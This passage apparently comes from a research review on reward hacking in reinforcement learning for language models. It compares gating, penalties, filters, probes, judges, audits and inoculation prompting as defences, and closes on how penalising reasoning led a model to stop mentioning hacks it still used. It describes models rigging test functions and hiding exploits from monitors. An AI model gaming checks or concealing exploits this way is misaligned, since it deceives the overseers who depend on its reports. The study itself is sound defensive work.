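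The proof compares the two behaviours outcome by outcome, and the easy one always earns at least as much as the hard one. An answer's advantage under GRPO never falls when its reward rises, so the easy behaviour has the higher expected advantage at every point in training. The hard behaviour can still grow for a while if it starts out more common. In a simulation that began with 45% hard and 5% easy answers, the share of hard answers rose at first, but easy answers reached 99% after about 10,000 updates.

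This result explains how a rare exploit can overtake a more common honest solution, which the sampling explanation left open. In the simplest case, if both earned the reward every time, the more common one would take over. But honest attempts at hard problems sometimes fail, while a rigged test function always passes. Setting $\eta = 0$ describes this competition, and the theorem then implies that the exploit eventually takes over however rare it is at first, even without a drug-like error or knowledge of the evaluator.

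The eventual takeover can be slow; in one simulation it took a million updates. The theorem also assumes a fixed success rate $\rho$, but real training can raise $\rho$ and so shrink the exploit's lead.

### Why a smaller weight is not a reliable fix

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps. One side reward went to answers shorter than 200 tokens, and another to negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows pass@4, the share of test problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts.

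| Training reward | Brevity, Qwen3-4B | Negative answers, Qwen3-4B | Negative answers, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| 90% correctness, 10% side reward | 0.213 | 0.616 | 0.040 |
| Side reward only if correct | 0.581 | 0.632 | 0.494 |

With the equal sum and the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B stopped reasoning and wrote a guess in about nine tokens. All these runs used PPO-style clipping with limits of 20% and 28%, so clipping the update did not prevent the takeovers. A weak KL penalty did not prevent them either, and a strong one kept the models from learning much.

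Giving the side reward a small weight fails because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which cancels the weight on the hardest prompts. If none of the eight answers in a group is correct, only the side reward distinguishes them, and a lone short answer gets an advantage of 2.65 whether the weight is 50% or 10%. When each answer has a 5% chance of being correct, about 66% of groups contain no correct answer.

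In Li and colleagues' simulations, where the two rewards are never earned together, the safe weight for the side reward depends on the success rate $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.5$, the side reward can safely be worth about half as much as the main one if the hard behaviour starts out dominant. At $\rho = 0.2$ or below, even a side reward worth a thousandth of the main one is too large. The theorem does not cover unequal weights, so these limits come from simulation alone.

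On Qwen3-1.7B with the reward for negative answers, every weight from 10% to 50% led to collapse, and smaller weights only delayed it. Qwen3-4B with a weight of 10% did not collapse within its 500-step run, but it might have done so later. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and an equal sum, accuracy matched that of training on correctness alone for most of the run, then fell to 0.044.

Bounding the rewards would not have helped. Li and colleagues passed each reward through a log-sigmoid and added the results. Because each reward takes only two values, its transformed version does too, and GRPO computes the same advantages as it would from the plain sum.

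### Paying the side reward only for correct answers

The method in the table's last row, Trust-Anchored Gating, multiplies the side reward by the main one:

$$R = R_{\text{main}}\,\frac{1+\lambda R_{\text{side}}}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and every wrong answer earns 0. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO in the same three-behaviour model now converges to the hard behaviour from any starting mixture and for any positive $\lambda$, as long as the hard behaviour sometimes earns the main reward alone.

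On Qwen3-4B, gating cut answer length by 44% compared with training on correctness alone, but lowered pass@4 by about five percentage points. Gating still gives correct long answers some reward, which matters because pass@4 collapsed to 0.219 under a stricter rule that rewarded only answers that were both correct and short.

Gating also worked for programming. With a side reward for programs that exit almost immediately, adding the two rewards with equal weight cut Qwen3-4B's pass@4 to 0.108, compared with 0.585 with gating and 0.593 for correctness alone. Even with gating, the brevity reward lowered accuracy more for Llama models. Correctness-only training reached an accuracy of 0.766 on both Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, while gating with the brevity reward gave 0.657 and 0.627, respectively.

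To choose which reward to trust, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and pick the reward that changes the model least, measured by KL divergence per token. This method picked correctness every time, but it would be a poor guide if the correctness check had a loophole. Gating keeps the side reward from competing with a sound check, but it doesn't fix a flawed one, and an exploit that passes the check also earns the side reward.

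*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports that gating stopped reward hacking in an agent whose main score gave partial credit, and recommends gating over adjusting weights. But if nearly every answer scores zero, the gate withholds the reward and the model learns nothing. To avoid this, the guide suggests starting with supervised examples, partial credit or easier tasks.

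### Removing the side reward too late

Li and colleagues compared gating with a method that automatically adjusts the weight of the side reward. Once more than half of the answers earned the side reward, its weight fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. Qwen3-4B still ended with a pass@4 of 0.222 in the brevity setting and 0.040 in the negative-answer setting.

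The addiction explanation predicts the opposite, because Redish's drug term disappears with the drug and the learned value then falls quickly. The sampling explanation fits better. By the time the side reward was gone, the model probably wrote so few full solutions that the correctness reward had little to reinforce except lucky guesses. Beigi and colleagues did repair their model, but exploits made up only 40% of its rollouts when the reward changed. A model's knowledge of the evaluator could also help a habit survive, but this experiment did not measure that knowledge.

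## Penalising, filtering and correcting exploit samples

Clipping and gating change the reward without checking which answers are exploits. A developer with a monitor (any test that flags suspected exploits) can also change what the model learns from each flagged answer. A penalty lowers the answer's reward before the algorithm computes advantages. A filter, which *Steering RL Training* calls screening, drops the answer so that it affects neither the group average nor the update.

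In the LeetCode example, suppose a group of 16 contains one correct program, three exploits and 12 failures. The table shows the GRPO advantages if the monitor flags exactly the three exploits.

| Treatment of exploits | Correct program | Each exploit | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Filter | +3.46 | – | −0.29 |
| Penalty of 3 points | +3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Penalty of 4 points | +3.46 | −1.15 | 0 |

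A 3-point penalty cancels the reward for passing the tests, so a caught exploit earns the same 0.5 points as a failure. If the group had no correct program, either the filter or the 3-point penalty would leave every remaining answer with the same reward, so the group would produce no update. Only the larger penalty makes exploits less likely on problems that the model never solves.

Both methods also work better before exploits take over. If 15 of the 16 answers are exploits and a filter removes them, the remaining answer's reward equals the average, so its advantage is zero. Applying a 3-point penalty to the exploits instead helps if the remaining answer is correct but does nothing if it is a failure, and late in a takeover the model writes few correct programs. Early in training, the monitor only has to stop an occasional exploit from earning the very large advantage it would otherwise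 get.

Developers can also filter out hacked examples before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* removed them, 1.2% of the total, from the data used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model then almost never hacked during reinforcement learning. Its true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any of the penalties or prompts tested in the study.

### A perfect monitor

*Steering RL Training* compared a 3-point penalty with filtering, using several monitors and training Qwen3-4B three times in each set-up. The perfect monitor used the real tests, which a developer unaware of the loophole would not have. With this monitor, the exploit rate was about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under the filter. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than models trained with the loophole closed, which surprised the researchers and remains unexplained.

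Some exploits remained under the filter because a related behaviour kept growing. The model also defined its own test function in some correct programs, which the monitor did not flag. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems and adds a rigged test function equally often to correct and incorrect programs. The filter removes the incorrect programs with rigged tests, so the remaining programs with rigged tests are all correct and earn 3.5 points each, while programs without them average 1.1. Training therefore reinforces the rigged function, even though no exploit contributes to an update. Under the penalty, programs average 1.1 points with or without the function, so the reward does not favour it.

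### Monitors that make mistakes

The researchers simulated weaker monitors by flipping some of the perfect monitor's labels. With a penalty from a 90% accurate monitor, the exploit rate averaged 15%. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, but with its penalty the exploit rate was 0%, and no run produced more than three exploits.

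*Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may have detected precursors of hacking. Alternatively, the two monitors may have made different mistakes. Flipping 10% of labels at random lets about 10% of exploits through, whereas a monitor with low accuracy can still miss few exploits if most of its errors are false alarms. A language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was only about 50% accurate during training but caught roughly 85–95% of exploits, and penalising the samples it flagged still gave some protection.

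The difference could also be due to chance. Most runs in the benchmark ended with either almost no hacking or a rate of 40–60%, and the 15% average reflects one failure in three runs. If a penalty failed in a third of runs with either monitor, all three probe runs would still succeed about 30% of the time.

The failed run does show how a penalty can be too small. By about step 100, exploits made up 20% of rollouts. The monitor caught 90% of them, which earned 0.5 points each, while the rest earned 3.5. The average was

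$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

which is more than a failure earns. An honest attempt with a solve rate of $s$ averages $0.5 + 3s$, so exploits still paid better on problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time. Raising the penalty to 4 points would lower the exploits' average to −0.1. In general, if the monitor catches a fraction $c$ of exploits and raises no false alarms, the penalty must exceed $3/c$ points to make exploits worse than failures. That is 3.3 points at 90% and 4.3 at 70%.

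A smaller penalty can be enough if the model is good at the task. In *Countdown-Code*, a correct answer earned 1 point, a failure 0 and a detected exploit between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the penalty. Exploits still scored more than failures, but even the smallest penalty suppressed most of them, and larger penalties worked better. With the largest penalty, honest attempts scored more on average than exploits once the model could solve more than a quarter of the puzzles. Increasing the penalty also helped on other tasks, reducing the share of accepted programs that hard-coded answers from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

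Filters failed more often than penalties in the LeetCode benchmark. The exploit rate ended above 20% in four filtered runs but only one penalised run. This is partly because false alarms remove honest answers, which gives any missed exploit more influence over the update. In one filtered run, the model's answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, where the judge was much less accurate. The judge began to flag nearly everything, and the exploits it missed made up almost all of the answers left after filtering.

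False alarms also reduced coding skill. The correlation between a monitor's accuracy and the final solve rate was 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for filters. At equal accuracy, filtered models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised ones (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3 points). GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a mistaken penalty also discourages the good code in that answer, while a mistaken filter only discards it. The choice between penalties and filters therefore depends on whether the developer worries more about missed exploits or lost skill.

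### Advantage Modification

A monitor can also give a score instead of a yes-or-no label. *From Rebound to Remedy* uses its shortcut direction, the same one that served as a detector, to set the size of a penalty. For each answer $i$, the method projects the model's activations $h_i$ onto the direction $d$ to get a score $s_i = h_i \cdot d$. It then compares this score with the others in the group:

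$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\max(\sigma_s,\, 0.1)}.$$

Here $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Only answers with a positive $z_i$ lose reward. This stops the model from earning a bonus by pushing its shortcut score below average. The two versions of the penalty are

$$r'_i = r_i - \alpha z_i \quad \text{(additive)}, \qquad r'_i = r_i\,[1 - \alpha S(z_i)] \quad \text{(multiplicative)},$$

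where $S$ is the sigmoid function and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The paper describes $h_i$ as coming from the last token of the prompt, but the model has not written anything at that point, so all the answers would get the same score. The method presumably reads the answer's activations.

Despite its name, Advantage Modification changes the rewards, and GRPO then computes the advantages from them. Suppose a group contains 15 exploits and one correct program, each with a reward of 3.5 points. Every advantage is zero, so discounting the advantages would have no effect. If the penalty first lowers only the exploits' rewards, the correct program gets an advantage of +3.87 and each exploit gets a negative one.

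The penalty also shrinks as exploits make up more of a group, because $z_i$ measures how unusual an answer is. The next table shows each exploit's reward after the penalty, assuming that all exploits share one shortcut score, all failures share a lower one, and the floor of 0.1 has no effect. A failure still earns 0.5.

| Exploits among 16 answers | Additive, α = 2 | Multiplicative, α = 1 | Multiplicative, α = 2 |
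|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.25 | 0.07 | −3.36 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.53 | −2.45 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 0.94 | −1.62 |
| 15 | 2.98 | 1.53 | −0.45 |

All three versions stop a lone exploit, but only the multiplicative penalty with $\alpha = 2$ keeps exploits below failures once exploits are common. This matches the results for Phi-4-mini-instruct, where the final exploit rate was 84.0% with the multiplicative penalty at $\alpha = 1$, 64.8% with the additive penalty at $\alpha = 2$, and 24.9% with the multiplicative penalty at $\alpha = 2$.

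The researchers compared their method with two others. One removes the shortcut direction from the activations while the model writes, and the other penalises any answer that Claude 4.5 Haiku classifies as exploiting the evaluator. They measured exploits with the loophole open and the share of LeetCode problems solved with it closed.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: exploits | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: exploits | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
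|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed during writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Additive, α = 2 | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative, α = 2 | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Loophole closed, no intervention | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative version also cut exploits from 79.0% to 18.1% on Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% on Qwen3-8B. These are large reductions, but an exploit rate of 15–25% is still far above the near-zero rates in the LeetCode benchmark. Its advantage over the judge is also modest, and the researchers chose $\alpha = 2$ because it worked well on Phi-4-mini-instruct.

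With $\alpha = 2$, any answer with an above-average shortcut score, even a correct program, loses its entire reward or more. In an environment without a loophole, this should penalise many honest answers roughly at random. It did surprisingly little harm, with solve rates of 15.0% for Phi-4-mini-instruct and 6.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Random penalties shrink the average reward difference between correct and failed programs but do not reverse it, and GRPO's rescaling restores much of the signal's strength.

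### Correcting the update with audits

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* bases its correction on audits because the training record alone is not enough to distinguish exploits from correct answers. Each audit checks an answer and rules out any account of which answers are correct if it disagrees with the audit's verdict.

Following the gradient that lowers the probability of the audited exploits can also lower the probability of correct answers, because the two share parameters. The paper's method, projected audit correction, first removes the part of this gradient that would change how fast total acceptance is rising. If acceptance rises at the same rate as before and exploits grow more slowly, correct answers must grow faster by the same amount.

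For example, suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, each with its own logit: a correct answer with probability 0.3, an exploit with probability 0.3 and a failure with probability 0.4. For each unit of strength, the unprojected correction lowers the exploit's logit by 0.21 but raises the failure's by 0.12 and the correct answer's by only 0.09. The projected correction lowers the exploit's logit by 0.15, raises the correct answer's by 0.15 and does not change the failure's.

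Theorem 5.1 gives the effect on the hacked share. In the notation of the earlier growth condition, $z$ is now the log-odds of an exploit against a correct answer, $p$ is the acceptance rate, $q$ is the hacked share and $g$ is the reward gradient. If $p_H$ is the probability of an exploit, $P_\perp$ removes the component along $g$, and $\lambda$ sets the correction's strength, then

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot g}_{\text{pull of the verifier}} - \underbrace{\frac{\lambda\,\lVert P_\perp \nabla p_H\rVert^2}{p\,q\,(1-q)}}_{\text{correction}}.$$

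The hacked share falls when the correction exceeds the verifier's pull. Exploits can still become more common in absolute terms if total acceptance is rising quickly. For their probability to fall too, the correction must satisfy the condition

$$\lambda\,\lVert P_\perp \nabla p_H\rVert^2 > \nabla p_H \cdot g.$$

In the three-output example, the verifier's reward reinforces the correct answer and the exploit equally, so any positive $\lambda$ lowers the hacked share. But the exploit's probability falls only if $\lambda$ is above 0.96.

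Besides the assumptions behind the growth condition, the theorem requires the audits to cover every exploit the model might produce. The paper also tests the method under looser conditions, on the digit-replacement task in which Qwen2-0.5B learned to copy a faulty hint. Over five seeds, ordinary GRPO averaged 2.2% correct answers at the end of training. GRPO with the correction averaged 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

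The result from auditing a quarter of the accepted answers is more useful than the result from auditing all of them, because a developer who could audit everything could train on correctness directly. Partial audits probably worked so well because every exploit used the same trick. Making the audited copies less likely also made the unaudited ones less likely, through the shared parameters. An environment with many unrelated exploits would need audits of each kind. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers would also be hard at scale. In a run with 25,000 rollouts per step, half of them accepted, it would take about 3,000 reliable checks per step.

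### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting permits the exploit during training instead of punishing it. The developer adds an instruction to use the loophole, trains the model, and removes the instruction afterwards, hoping the model will learn to exploit the loophole only when told to.

In *Countdown-Code*, the added text explained that the model could rewrite the checking function to always return `True`. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time in training, but almost never once the researchers removed the text. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, true reward fell early in training and recovered only partly, which did not happen with reward penalties.

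*Steering RL Training* reported weaker results. Some inoculated models rarely exploited the loophole without the instruction, but others exploited it almost as often as models trained with no protection. The most protective prompt described the loophole and stated that the model's sole aim was to pass the tests, but it also reduced coding performance the most.

One possible reason for the difference is that the *Countdown-Code* models had already seen the exploit in their fine-tuning data. They could follow the instruction almost immediately, and once every answer in a group is an exploit, GRPO makes no further update from the reward. In the LeetCode runs, the model had to learn the exploit over many updates, so exploiting had more chance to spread to prompts without the instruction. If this is right, inoculation should work best for exploits that a developer already knows and can describe.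 But a developer who knows the exploit can often close the loophole instead, so that the model trains on the real task.

### What Xiaomi did in a large run

*MiMo-V2.6*, published in October 2026, describes how Xiaomi combined several of these methods in production. Before reinforcement learning, the company trained the model on examples of its own earlier hacks, rewritten so that the model recognises the faulty reasoning and returns to the task. An AI agent then searched the training environments for exploits and found many that had not appeared in earlier training. Xiaomi fixed the exploits the agent found and repeated the search until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

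During the run, a grading model inspected answers in groups for most coding tasks. Confirmed hacks received zero reward before the algorithm recomputed the group's average, the same order as in Advantage Modification. Separate audits of the model's work checked for new shortcuts so that engineers could close them.

Giving a confirmed hack zero reward scores it the same as a failure, as the 3-point penalty in the LeetCode benchmark does, so it has the same weakness if the grader misses some hacks. The grader also compared answers only in groups that contained both passes and failures. If all 16 answers in a group passed by hacking, the grader would not correct them, but the run would not reinforce them either, because it discarded such groups.

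All grading together accounted for 12.7% of the larger model's $2.6 million reinforcement learning cost, or about $330,000. Xiaomi doesn't report a comparable run without the zero-reward rule, so the low rate of confirmed hacks could be due more to the cleaned environments than to the penalty.

### Can a penalty teach concealment?

The main objection to all these penalties is that they punish only exploits that a monitor recognises. Suppose an obvious exploit and a disguised one both pass the tests and earn 3.5 points. If the monitor catches only the obvious one, a 3-point penalty cuts its reward to 0.5 and leaves the disguised one at 3.5. The feedback loop that spreads exploits will then spread the disguise, even without any intent to deceive. A filter has a similar effect, because it removes the obvious exploits and leaves the disguised ones to be reinforced.

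The risk is greatest when the penalty depends on the model's written reasoning, because a model can stop mentioning an exploit but keep using it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the measurements. The run was small and did not contribute to a released model. Hacking-related words became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

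If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, hacks not mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

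Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can instead base penalties on what a program does, such as whether it replaces a test function or edits a protected file. This removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but training still favours exploits that the check misses. Some audits should therefore have no effect on the reward, so that training does not select for answers that fool them.
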